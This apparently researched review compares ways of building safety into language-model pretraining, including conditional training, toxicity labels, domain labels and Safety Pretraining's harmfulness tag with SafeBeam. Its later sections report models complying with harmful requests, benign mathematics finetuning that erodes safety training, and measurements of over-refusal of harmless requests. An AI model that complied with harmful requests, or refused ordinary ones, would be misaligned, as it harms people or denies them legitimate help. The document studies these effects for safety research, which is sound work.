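The researchers tested the code models on HumanEval, giving each model 10 or 100 attempts at writing each function and counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed all the checks. Conditional training lost its lead on this test. Filtering and both regression methods matched or beat it, and unlikelihood training came last. The methods that used style scores generally fell further behind standard pretraining than they had on the language tests, and only filtering caught up with standard pretraining, when the models had 100 attempts.

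One possible cause is that the researchers allowed only one label per attempt in this test, so the conditional model had to write whole functions in a format it had rarely seen. Filtered models use no labels, so they avoid this problem. Another possibility is that tidily formatted files tend to contain better code, so four passes through the tidiest quarter of the corpus would be good preparation for the test.

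The HumanEval results also weaken the claim about the Pareto frontier. On code, filtering diverged most from Codex but had the best HumanEval results of any method that used the scores. If ability is measured by working programs instead of similarity to Codex, filtering beats conditional training on both ability and style, and conditional training is no longer on the frontier for that task. Korbak and colleagues mention HumanEval in their conclusion as an exception to their preference for conditional training, and it is a fairly large exception for anyone who wants good code.

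### Less varied output

A model can avoid offensive text by repeating the same few harmless sentences, and neither a low misalignment score nor a good GLUE result would reveal this. The researchers therefore measured variety in 2,048 passages from each toxicity and private-data model. They used entropy to measure how varied the vocabulary was across passages, since entropy is higher when a model spreads its output over many different tokens. They measured repetition within a passage by the share of its tokens that were distinct.

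Conditional training reduced entropy, and filtering did so to a lesser degree, but models trained with either method repeated themselves within a passage about as little as the standard model. Unlikelihood training and the two regression methods produced models with normal entropy and slightly more repetition. This is odd for unlikelihood training, which was originally designed to reduce repetition, but here it penalised low-scoring sentences rather than repeated words.

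None of the changes was severe. Some narrowing is expected when a model imitates only part of a corpus, and that part is small here because only about 5% of sentences pass the threshold. A developer might mind the narrowing more in the private-data experiment, where asking for "good" text excludes nearly everything about identifiable people and places.

### What can a model of this size show?

GPT-3, the reference point for measuring ability, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many as the models in the comparison. Using small models made the study possible, because testing six methods on three tasks requires 18 pretraining runs before any tuning, and very few groups could afford that with large models. It also let the researchers keep the architecture and the number of training tokens constant. The results are therefore good evidence that the same scores can have very different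 effects depending on how a developer uses them, and that simple methods can beat more complex ones borrowed from reinforcement learning.

These results are weaker evidence of exactly how the methods rank. Filtering and conditional training were close on several measures, and filtering removed whole documents while conditional training labelled sentences or lines. The published variation in GLUE scores comes from repeated finetuning of the same pretrained models, so it doesn't show how much a second pretraining run would have changed the result.

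Such small models also can't show how labels affect an assistant that follows instructions, or one that knows enough to help with something dangerous. Korbak and colleagues call their tasks "toy tasks". When a reader asked whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, they said they weren't sure, but thought the steady improvement with more data might be weak evidence of improvement with larger models too.

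The comparison is from early 2023, and filtering, the strongest alternative to conditional training, has developed since then. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents and works with imperfect labels. A developer could use such a filter to delete a name and keep the rest of the page, whereas the 2023 filter discarded three quarters of the documents.

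## Does labelling toxic text work in larger models?

Korbak and colleagues left open whether labels would work in models with billions of parameters. At about the same time, a team at NVIDIA was testing this in models of 357 million, 1.3 billion and 8.3 billion parameters, all trained from scratch (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, February 2023). The largest has 67 times as many parameters as Korbak's models and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, about 90 times as many.

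### MEDA and INST

The NVIDIA team assembled a corpus of 339 billion tokens from 15 collections, most of it web pages, and cut it into samples of 2,000 tokens. Perspective scored each sample for toxicity. About 4.1% scored 0.5 or more, and 34.6% scored below 0.1. Toxic samples made up 18% of BookCorpus2, a collection of books, but 0.1% of a collection of medical research abstracts.

The researchers put a label in front of some samples, using ordinary text instead of new control tokens, and tried two forms. MEDA ("meta-data augmentation") uses a label that looks like a score, with "toxicity: 0.1" for non-toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic ones. Only these two values occur, so a sample that scored 0.8 also gets "toxicity: 0.5". INST ("instruction augmentation") uses plain sentences, picked at random from a short list. A non-toxic sample might begin with "This is a non-toxic post" or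 with an instruction to complete the text "in a respectable manner".

Samples that score 0.5 or more can get the toxic label, and those below 0.1 can get the non-toxic one. The 61% in between never get a label. The researchers also left some eligible samples unlabelled so that the model would see toxic and clean text in its ordinary form too. Under INST, they labelled 90% of the eligible samples at each end, or about 3.7% of the corpus as toxic and 31% as non-toxic. Under MEDA, they labelled the same share as toxic but only half of the eligible clean samples, or 17% of the corpus.

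This makes the "toxic" label much closer to the everyday meaning of the word than Korbak's "bad" label, which covered 95% of sentences. But each label covers 2,000 tokens, so a sample labelled non-toxic can still contain an insult. The score also depends on how the text is split. One document of about 9,900 characters scored 0.09 as a whole, which would count as non-toxic, but its two halves averaged 0.24, and a sample with that score would get no label. The team therefore scored the samples exactly as the model would see them.

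### Toxicity with and without the label

The researchers ran the full RealToxicityPrompts test twice, once with the non-toxic label in front of every prompt, including the toxic prompts, and once with no label. For comparison, they trained filtered models, replacing every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a cleaner one so that all models saw the same amount of text. These are the toxicity probabilities for the models trained on 150 million samples, where lower is better:

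| Method | 357 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtering | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| INST, no label at generation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| INST, non-toxic label at generation | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

At 8.3 billion parameters, INST with the label reduced toxicity probability by 69.5%, compared with 19.6% for filtering. If every prompt carried the same risk, INST would cut the chance of a toxic continuation from about 1.7% to 0.5%. The team trained each of the two smaller sizes on both 96 million and 150 million samples. Across those four models, the average reduction was 61% for INST, 54% for MEDA and 17% for filtering.

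Larger model size alone did not reduce toxicity (first row), but the reduction from INST with the label rose from 60% to 64% to 70% as the models grew. The paper gives one result per configuration, so part of this rise may be chance, but the effect shows no sign of shrinking with size.

Nearly all of the improvement depends on putting the label in front of the prompt at generation. Without the label, INST reduced toxicity probability by an average of 8% in the four smaller models and by 13% in the largest. Filtering reduced it more in every configuration, so a developer who plans to release the model without the label would do better to filter.

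The models' poor performance without a label is a little surprising. Most of the toxic samples were labelled, so only about 0.6% of the unlabelled text under INST scored 0.5 or more, and a model that imitated this text should have produced fairly clean output. Many toxic phrases probably come from samples with middling scores, since a 2,000-token passage can score 0.3 overall and still contain a few offensive sentences. This would also explain why filtering out every sample that scored 0.5 or more lowered toxicity probability by less than a fifth.

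The 8.3-billion-parameter model improved less on the test's other measure, expected maximum toxicity. With INST and the label, the score fell by 34%, from 0.43 to 0.28, while filtering reduced it by 8%. Perspective gives even harmless text a score somewhat above zero, so the highest of 25 scores can't fall very far.

As in Korbak's experiments, the same scorer labelled the training text and graded the output. The NVIDIA team cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective's scores and people's judgements. The test covers only 20 tokens after each prompt, so it doesn't show whether the label still affects the text several paragraphs later. Perspective had changed since 2020, so these figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones for GPT-2.

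### Was the filter strict enough?

The comparison with filtering favours labels. The filter removed the most toxic 4% of samples, while the non-toxic label marks text from the cleanest third of the corpus. Requesting that label therefore also steers the model away from the moderately toxic text that the filter kept.

Prabhumoye and colleagues tried stricter filters on the 357-million-parameter model with 96 million samples. A threshold of 0.4 removed 8% of the samples and reduced toxicity probability by 31%, and a threshold of 0.35 reduced it by 37%. The 37% reduction is twice that of the original filter but well short of the 59% for INST with the label. The researchers did not try even lower thresholds because they expected trouble finding enough clean text to replace what they removed.

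A filter as strict as the label would keep only samples that score below 0.1. These contain about 117 billion tokens, and training on 96 million samples takes 192 billion, so training would have required fewer than two passes over the clean text. Korbak's filtered models were trained with about four passes over theirs. The experiment was therefore feasible, and without it we can't tell how much of INST's lead comes from labelling and how much from a stricter threshold for clean text.

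The team also filtered whole documents, as earlier researchers had done. This removed 2.5% of documents and reduced toxicity probability by only 4.6%, compared with 16% for the sample-level filter at the same model size. The team attributes the difference to filtering samples instead of documents. But this may not be the main cause, because the document filter also removed less text, and the team didn't replace the text it removed.

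### Other abilities and other methods

One argument for labelling is that a model needs to be trained on toxic text to recognise it. To test this, the researchers gave each model 32 examples and had it classify whether a text was offensive, intentionally insulting or lewd, and whether it targeted a group or an individual. They measured performance by area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 50. At 8.3 billion parameters, the standard model scored 54.7, the filtered model 61.0 and the INST model 61.7.

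In the smaller models, filtering that replaced toxic samples with clean ones improved the score by 2.5%, slightly more than the 1.3% improvement from INST. The document filter, which didn't replace what it removed, lowered the score by 8%. Most of the smaller models scored close to 50, so these differences may not mean much.

General ability hardly changed. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the 8.3-billion-parameter models averaged 64.9 with standard pretraining, 64.8 with filtering and 65.3 with INST. But the researchers ran these tests without labels, whereas the good toxicity results came from using the same model with a label. Only one ability test, writing a short description from structured data, included the label, and the smaller models did about as well with it as without it.

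The paper also compares INST with two methods that correct a model after it has been trained. One of them, SGEAT, which an NVIDIA team published in 2022, finetunes a model on non-toxic text that the model itself generated. At 357 million parameters, SGEAT reduced toxicity probability by 38% and INST by 60%. SGEAT also raised perplexity by 9%, compared with 0.85% for INST.

DExperts leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its predictions during generation using two other models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced toxicity probability by 69.5%, more than the 63.5% for INST, but accuracy on the ability tests fell by 15%, compared with 1.3% for INST. The accuracy comparison is uneven, because DExperts affects accuracy only while it is steering the model, and INST was tested without its label. The figures for the two older methods also come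 from earlier experiments with different baselines and possibly another version of Perspective.

### How much of the corpus needs a label?

Labelling only part of a corpus saves scoring costs, and the NVIDIA team measured what happens to toxicity when the share falls. They kept the toxic label on 3.7% of samples and varied the share that carried the non-toxic label. These are the toxicity probabilities with the label at generation:

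| Model | 3.8% labelled non-toxic | 17% | 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million parameters, 96 million samples | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 357 million parameters, 150 million samples | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 96 million samples | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 150 million samples | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The larger model needed fewer labels. With 96 million samples, it did as well when 3.8% of them carried the non-toxic label as when 31% did. That is promising for much larger models, where scoring the whole corpus costs the most. Both sizes did worse at 3.8% when they trained on more samples, and the reason is less clear, since the number of labelled samples grew in proportion. In this experiment, the team scored the whole corpus and then withheld labels at random. A developer who scored only a random part would save money, but toxic text in the rest would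 go unlabelled.

The label share also explains most of INST's lead over MEDA. INST labelled 90% of the eligible clean samples and MEDA only 50%. When the researchers raised MEDA to 90% in the smallest configuration, it reduced toxicity probability by 59.9%, against 59.3% for INST, so a plain-language instruction worked no better than a short tag at equal shares. They still preferred MEDA at 50% because it averaged higher across all the tests. Much of that difference came from the bias-detection test, where the 90% model scored 47.6, slightly worse than guessing.

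Finer labels worked less well than the two fixed values. When another version of MEDA labelled each sample with its actual score to two decimal places, such as 0.01 or 0.67, toxicity probability fell by only 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. (The paper's full results give 50% for what appears to be the same fixed-value model.) One likely reason the finer labels did worse is that they divide the clean samples among about ten labels, so each label has fewer examples, and the difference between scores of 0.03 and 0.04 is mostly noise.

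### PaLM 2

Google used control tokens in pretraining PaLM 2, a large language model it released in 2023. This account is second-hand, based on two papers that discuss the technical report by Anil and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues cite the report as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data, but they give no figures.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which introduces an open corpus, reviews what other developers have disclosed about their training data. It reports that Google used Perspective to identify toxic text for PaLM 2, but didn't state the threshold or the unit of text scored, such as a sentence or document. Google also didn't explain the control tokens in enough detail for anyone to repeat the work. PaLM 2 shows that a major developer found the method practical at its scale, but the two accounts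 can't show how much the labels contributed.

According to the same review, OpenAI removed documents that broke its usage policies before training GPT-4, whereas Meta appears to have left toxic text in the data for Llama 2 and dealt with the problem in a later stage of training.

### Web addresses as labels

Toxicity labels require a scorer, but most web corpora already record where each page came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used this information as a label, much as CTRL had done with its source codes. Their method, MeCo, starts each document with its website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model receives the domain name as input but isn't trained to predict it, whereas Korbak's models were also trained to predict their labels. The researchers leave out the domain names for the last 10% of training so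 that the model also works without them.

They trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, mainly to find out whether addresses make training more efficient. At 1.6 billion, the average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 55.7 to 56.7, and MeCo needed only 160 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 240 billion. The gain was 0.2 points in the smallest model and 0.6 in both the 3-billion and 8-billion models. So labels need not harm general performance at these sizes, and here they slightly improved it.

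Without the final unlabelled stage, the model saw an address on every document and averaged only 50.3 when tested with no addresses, more than five points below standard pretraining. Leaving 10% of documents unlabelled throughout training raised the average to 56.4, nearly as good as saving the unlabelled documents for the end. A developer who labels the whole corpus therefore risks a model that works poorly for anyone who omits the label. INST avoided this problem by leaving about 65% of its samples unlabelled.

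Gao and colleagues measured harmful output by repeating Korbak's test on passages generated without a prompt. They report that putting en.wikipedia.org in front made the output several times less toxic, but they don't state the size of the model in this test. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, though by less. A standard model can learn some of what an address implies from links and citations in ordinary web pages.

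The Wikipedia label influenced the model even though English Wikipedia supplied only about 0.26% of the documents in the main corpus. But a model that imitates Wikipedia will also tend to write like an encyclopedia, and a developer might want informal, polite text. Prompting the model with half a sentence of web text could also weaken the effect, as it did in CTRL, but Gao and colleagues tested toxicity only without prompts.

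Web addresses also affect accuracy. On a test of common-sense questions, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7 with no address, 60.9 with the address of a trivia website and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Developers therefore have reason to repeat ability tests with whatever label they plan to use. The NVIDIA team did this for only one task.

Both toxicity labels and web addresses have to be chosen before training. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that controlling another property later requires training the model again. Their 3-billion-parameter model instead learned from 844 features of meaning derived from the internal activity of another language model. A separate part of the network processes these features, so a user's text can't overwrite them.

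That model still has fewer than half as many parameters as NVIDIA's largest. SafeLM, the main model of the Safety Pretraining project, has 1.7 billion. Castillo and colleagues describe ordinary next-token prediction as the norm in 2026, and say developers try to control the model's behaviour only in the last 1% of training tokens or during generation.

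## How does Safety Pretraining's harmfulness tag work, and how much does it add?

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scatters a special token, the harmfulness tag, through unsafe passages and leaves it out of safe ones, whereas the methods described so far put the label before the text it describes. The model therefore learns to predict from a passage's wording whether a tag is likely to come next. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses this prediction to steer away from unsafe text.

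The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the companies DatologyAI and Gray Swan AI, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, about a fifth the size of NVIDIA's largest. The download page for one of these models, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists 600 billion training tokens. Besides reducing toxicity, the researchers wanted models to refuse requests for help with things like hacking, fraud or violence, so they measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or prompts that a model goes along with. They also rewrote much of the training text, which makes it harder to tell how much the tag adds.

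### Scoring and tagging unsafe text

Each text gets a safety score from 0 to 5, and higher is worse. The scoring rules are strict at the lower end:

| Score | Examples from the scoring rules |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a casual mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, mild medical or legal advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, a brief mention of self-harm |
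| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of violence |
| 5 | Threats, hate speech, instructions for illegal acts, personal information published without consent |

To score a whole corpus, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply these rules to a sample of web pages, then finetuned a lightweight classifier on the results. They also had Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model, score the texts using the same rules. Each text received the higher of the classifier's and Qwen's scores, which catches more unsafe text but also gives more harmless text a score above zero.

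Scoring took a lot of computation here because one of the scorers had 7 billion parameters, about four times as many as the 1.7-billion-parameter language model. If training on a token takes three times as much computation as scoring it with a model of the same size, running this scorer over the whole corpus takes about 1.4 times as much computation as training the language model on it once.

The program that inserts the tags goes through an unsafe text word by word. Before every word except the first, it inserts the tag with a fixed probability, which was 5% in the main experiments. A 400-word passage gets about 20 tags, and a short sentence usually gets one or none. If TAG stands for the token, a tagged sentence might look like this:

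> Everyone from that town is a liar and a thief, TAG and nobody should rent to them.

A safe text never contains the tag. The paper doesn't specify the score at which a text counts as unsafe for tagging.

### Predicting the label instead of following it

Korbak's "good" token comes before the text and acts as an instruction, so the model learns p(text | label). The harmfulness tag comes after at least some of the text, so the model also learns something close to p(label | text), the probability that the text it has just read is unsafe, which in effect lets it score text itself.

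The size of the tag's probability follows from how the program inserts it. Let s be the text so far. The next token can be a tag only if the passage is unsafe, and in that case it is a tag 5% of the time:

p(tag | s) = p(unsafe | s) × 0.05 + p(safe | s) × 0 = 0.05 × p(unsafe | s)

A well-trained model therefore gives the tag a probability of at most about 0.05. If it gives the tag a probability of 0.04, it estimates an 80% chance (0.04 / 0.05) that the passage is unsafe. "Unsafe" here means the scorers would have rated the passage unsafe, so the model also learns their mistakes.

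Because the tags are spread over the whole passage, some appear before the harmful part begins. To predict those tags, the model has to judge from the earlier text whether harmful content will follow. This is useful during generation, when the rest of the text doesn't exist yet.

Safety Pretraining adds the tag so that the model learns to predict the label. Korbak's models also learned to predict labels, but only as a side effect, and they predicted each label before seeing the sentence it described.

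Safety Pretraining also doesn't require putting anything before a user's prompt. Safe training text has no tags, so an ordinary prompt already has the same format. In NVIDIA's models, by contrast, most of the reduction in toxicity disappeared when the researchers left out the non-toxic label.

The lack of a tag is a weak signal over short stretches, though. An unsafe passage has a 36% chance of containing no tag in its first 20 insertion points (0.95²⁰), so the model trains on many unsafe openings that are untagged, just like safe text. Training on tagged text therefore only weakly discourages the model from producing such openings during ordinary generation.

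Over a long passage, the absence of tags becomes strong evidence that the text is safe. Suppose the wording of a 40-word prompt suggests an 80% chance that it is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1. Only about 13% of unsafe passages would reach that length without a tag, so an ideal model would multiply the odds by 0.13 and lower its estimate to about 34%. But users don't put harmfulness tags in their prompts, so the model would underestimate the danger of a long harmful prompt. This would be a problem for a program that stopped whenever the tag's probability passed a fixed limit. SafeBeam is less affected because it only compares continuations of the same prompt that are about the same length. The missing tags lower the odds for all of them by about the same factor, so their order stays the same.

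Maini and colleagues also tried inserting tags at 3% and 10% of positions, but 5% gave the lowest ASR. They describe 5% as a balance between keeping the tags sparse and giving the model enough of them to learn from. They don't report the ASR for the other two rates, so it's unclear how much the choice matters.

### How SafeBeam chooses a continuation

Beam search, an established method of generating text, keeps several partial answers, called beams. At each step, it extends every beam with several likely next tokens, adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each extended text, and keeps the texts with the highest totals.

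SafeBeam adds a check before the last of these steps. For each candidate, the program reads the model's probability that the next token is the harmfulness tag. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable texts from the rest. The check uses only the tag's probability, so the tag doesn't have to appear in the output.

Suppose there are four candidates and the program keeps two. The numbers in this example are invented, and the logarithms are to base 10:

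| Candidate | Log-probability | Tag probability | Implied chance of being unsafe | Beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | 0.040 | 80% | keeps | drops |
| B | −1.2 | 0.004 | 8% | keeps | keeps |
| C | −1.5 | 0.030 | 60% | drops | drops |
| D | −2.0 | 0.001 | 2% | drops | keeps |

Ordinary beam search keeps A and B because they are the most probable. SafeBeam first removes A and C, which have the highest tag probabilities. That leaves B and D, so it keeps both, even though D is only a tenth as probable as A. In practice, there are more candidates. If SafeBeam keeps 10 beams and tries 10 next tokens for each, it discards the 50 of the 100 candidates with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the 10 most probable of the rest.

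SafeBeam always drops half of the candidates, however safe or unsafe they are. It would remove two harmless texts, perhaps including the most natural one, even if all four candidates had tag probabilities below 0.001. It would also keep two candidates when all four were almost certainly unsafe. The method therefore needs at least one acceptable candidate, such as the beginning of a refusal, and a model trained on many refusals is more likely to produce one.

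SafeBeam's rule is cruder than the one conditional training approximates, which multiplies a text's ordinary probability by the chance that it is good. In the example, multiplying each candidate's probability by its chance of being safe gives 0.020 for A, 0.058 for B, 0.013 for C and 0.010 for D, so a search that used these products would keep B and A. SafeBeam rejects A because it ranks candidates by safety before considering their probability. This makes it more cautious, but may also make its text less natural.

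SafeBeam's extra check can require a lot of computation, although Maini and colleagues describe it as lightweight. Ordinary beam search runs the model once per beam at each step. SafeBeam has to run the model on every candidate to find the tag's probability, so the example with 10 beams and 10 next tokens per beam requires 100 runs per step instead of 10. Conditional training adds one token to the prompt and otherwise uses the same amount of computation as ordinary generation.

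### Rephrasing, refusals and moral education

The tag was the last of several changes to the training data. The others replaced unsafe text with new text written by a language model.

Safety Pretraining used Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to rewrite texts with scores from 1 to 3 in an educational form, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and a child. The instructions were to keep the ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. The rewritten texts total more than 100 billion tokens. In one example, the original web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were connected to racism. The published part of the conversation omits the place and the year, so this kind of rewriting can lose facts as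 well as the original tone.

The researchers turned texts with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, explains why, and suggests an alternative if there is one. They replaced the speaker names "User" and "Assistant" with various personal names and occupations so that the model would see refusals in many settings.

For its moral education data, Safety Pretraining turned these dialogues into short articles like those on educational websites. The articles explain the ethical principle behind a refusal without the conversation format, which is meant to help the model apply the principle outside conversations.

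### What did each step contribute?

After pretraining, all the models went through the same basic finetuning on a collection of conversations, which taught them to follow instructions, and two safety datasets, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. The comparison is therefore between a standard model that had safety training only during finetuning and models that had it during both pretraining and finetuning.

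Immediately after this finetuning, there was little left to compare, because even the standard model went along with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The researchers therefore finetuned the models again, this time on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. This is benign finetuning, meaning further training on harmless data, and it is known to weaken earlier safety training. They then tested the models on four public sets of harmful requests. These were the results as they added one measure after another:

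| Pretraining data | ASR after benign finetuning |
|---|---|
| All text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rephrased text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% or 23.0% |
| The same, plus the harmfulness tag and SafeBeam | about 8% |

The figure for moral education is 20.0% in the paper's text but 23.0% in the chart that the text describes. A second chart also has 23.0% for safety pretraining without SafeBeam, so the higher figure is probably correct.

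Training on only the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn how to respond to unsafe patterns it has never seen.

But another possible reason is that the filter removed far more than dangerous material, because a score of 0 rules out even mild swearing and casual mentions of alcohol. Much of what it removed was probably ordinary writing about difficult subjects, including warnings and criticism. A looser filter that deleted only texts scored 4 or 5 might have had a different effect, but this experiment didn't test one.

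The model trained on safe text had seen harmful requests and refusals during the first finetuning, so the test measures how much of that training remained after training on the mathematics problems. The researchers don't report how often this model completed harmful prompts straight after pretraining, which would test the effect of deleting unsafe text more directly. The difference is five points and each version was apparently trained only once, so this is limited evidence that deletion backfires in general.

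Moral education brought the smallest gain by Maini and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it brought the largest. It lowered ASR by 2.1 points, or by 5.1 points if the figure of 20.0% is right. Rephrasing lowered it by 10.2 points compared with safe text alone, and refusals by 8.5. The last step lowered it by 14.7 points, from 23.0% to 8.3%. Moral education might have made a bigger difference if it had come before the refusals, since the two cover much of the same material.

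The last step probably involved more than adding tags. The earlier versions used score-0 text and rewritten text, which normally wouldn't contain passages to tag. The researchers must therefore have put at least some unsafe text back into the corpus to train the tagged model, which then learned from this text as well as from the tags. Nobody has published results for adding the same text back without tags, so the ladder can't separate the two effects.

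### How much of the last step needs SafeBeam?

The second chart compares the models at three stages of training, with and without SafeBeam:

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety finetuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign finetuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

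Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Safety Pretraining tested them with harmful requests rewritten as the beginnings of texts. Its discussion reports a fourfold reduction in attack success rate (ASR), from 44% for the standard model to 11% for the safety-pretrained model. The chart shows that this reduction requires SafeBeam. Without it, ASR falls by about a third, to 28.8%.

The well-known figure of about 8% after benign finetuning also requires SafeBeam. Without it, finetuning raises the safety-pretrained model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it complies with, from 0.7% to 23.0%. The paper describes this increase as marginal, which understates it, although the standard model's rise to 38.8% was much larger.

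It isn't entirely clear whether the 23.0% model had seen tags in pretraining. If it had, the tag didn't lower ASR by itself, because the model with moral education and no tag also scored 23.0%, and SafeBeam accounts for the whole 14.7-point reduction. If it hadn't, the chart compares an untagged model with a tagged model that uses SafeBeam, and there is no result for a tagged model without SafeBeam. The second reading seems more likely, because the model name on the download page for SafeLM-1.7B Instruct lists rephrasing, refusals and moral education but no tag, so a version without tags evidently exists. On either reading, none of the published figures shows the tag reducing ASR without SafeBeam.

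SafeBeam can't work without the tag's probability, so the 14.7-point reduction comes from the tag and SafeBeam together. It is still the largest reduction from any single step, and it removes nearly two thirds of the harmful responses that remain after the other measures.

The detector may not account for all of this reduction. Beam search tends to produce different text from random sampling even without a safety filter, and *Safety Pretraining* gives no results for ordinary beam search. A later paper that uses the same tag, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), compares SafeBeam with sampling from the ten most likely tokens. If *Safety Pretraining* made the same comparison, part of the gain could come from beam search. Running SafeBeam but discarding half of the candidates at random would test this.

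The researchers' grading method could also favour SafeBeam. They used a classifier from HarmBench, one of the four sets of harmful requests, which is instructed not to count vague or very short answers as harmful. A search that often discards the most natural continuation could therefore lower ASR by producing confused or irrelevant answers, which would be harmless but wouldn't show that the model had learned to refuse.

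The tagged models also received different finetuning. Maini and colleagues added a small share of tagged examples (10%, by their account) to the instruction-tuning data so that the models would keep interpreting the tag correctly. The untagged models didn't get these examples. The examples probably don't explain the whole difference, since a standard model that saw the tag only in finetuning still had an ASR of about 30%. But a developer who pretrains with tags and then finetunes without them can't count on getting the published results.

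The results from the three stages support one of the paper's main claims. After benign finetuning, each version had an ASR slightly below its base model's (38.8% against 44.1%, 23.0% against 28.8%, and 8.3% against 11.6%). Finetuning on mathematics problems seems to have undone most of the safety finetuning and brought back the behaviour from pretraining. If this pattern holds for other models, a base model's ASR is a good guide to how its finetuned version will behave after further finetuning has undone its safety training.

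### General ability and refusals of harmless requests

To check for side effects, the researchers gave four of the models nine tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The average scores were close: 42.8% for unchanged text, 42.7% for safe text only, 43.5% with rephrasing, and 42.9% with refusals and moral education as well. Maini and colleagues conclude that there was "no performance degradation on general tasks".

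Some scores fell slightly, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 35.2% with unchanged text to 33.3% with all the rewritten text. The drop appeared mainly when the rephrased text was added, which fits with the loss of details such as the place and date of the Duluth lynchings. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, accuracy fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, but the difference may mean little because these models are too small to do well on such problems. On MMLU, a broad test with four answers to choose from, all four models scored between 27% and 29%, so close to the 25% expected from guessing that the test can't reveal much damage.

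More importantly, none of the four models in this comparison used the tag. The results show that rewriting unsafe text does little harm to average scores, but they don't show how adding tags to the corpus or generating every answer with SafeBeam would affect those scores.

Safety Pretraining contradicts itself on whether its method makes models refuse harmless requests. In the introduction, it mentions "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refers the reader to the results. In the results section, however, it concludes that there seems to be no such loss of helpfulness, and it claims in a chart caption that helpfulness stayed the same or improved.

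The evidence comes from 300 requests in PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was helpful, unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal. Its instructions give an example of a partial refusal, in which the answer calls "killing time at the airport" unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. On this test, the safety-pretrained model was more helpful than the standard one.

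But the chart compares only standard and safety pretraining and has no separate result for SafeBeam. The judge's instructions included a fifth category for answers containing the harmfulness tag, so the researchers had prepared for this case. The 2026 paper tested SafeBeam on ordinary requests and found that introducing the safety measures earlier in pretraining produced more helpful answers, with slightly more refusals. For the original models, the lowest ASR was measured with SafeBeam, but the reassuring helpfulness results were apparently measured without it, so a developer can't assume that the same system would achieve both.

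## Do the labels have to be there from the start of pretraining?

Adding labels late would take much less compute, because a developer could score a small part of a corpus and train an existing base model on it for a while longer. Korbak and colleagues argue against this because a model from standard pretraining has already learned to produce insults or private data wherever they are likely, and later training has to undo that. They think it is better never to train the model to imitate such text by default.

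Maini and colleagues share this view, which they sum up as "alignment is not unlearning". They compare a model to an onion, because training after pretraining can peel away risks near the surface but not those the model learned early. If they are right, a model that sees labels only late in training should produce more undesired text than one that had them throughout, and further finetuning should bring back its old behaviour more easily.

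### Labels for the last half or the last tenth of training

Korbak and colleagues took models partway through standard pretraining, after 50% or 90% of the 3.32 billion tokens, and switched to labelled text for the rest. All the models saw the same documents in the same order. These were the results on private data, where the misalignment score is the number of detected items per character:

| Labels used for | Labelled tokens | Misalignment score | Characters per detected item |
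|---|---|---|---|
| All of training | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 | 770 |
| The last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 | 560 |
| The last 10% | about 330 million | 0.0023 | 430 |

(In one place the paper gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last run, evidently a slip, since that is the size of the whole corpus.)

The scores are in the claimed order, but the gap is smaller than the researchers say. They call labelling from the start "two to three times more effective" than labelling the last 10%, but the printed scores differ by a factor of 1.8. They also found a significant gap on toxicity. The advantage on code style is less clear. In a figure caption, the researchers say labelling from the start is better on all three tasks, but in the introduction they call it "equal or (sometimes dramatically) better".

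A model that gets its labels late also gets fewer of them, so the experiment can't separate timing from quantity. The score fell by 0.0003 to 0.0004 for each additional billion labelled tokens, both between the bottom two rows and between the top two. This is roughly what one would expect if only quantity mattered. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is "closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives.

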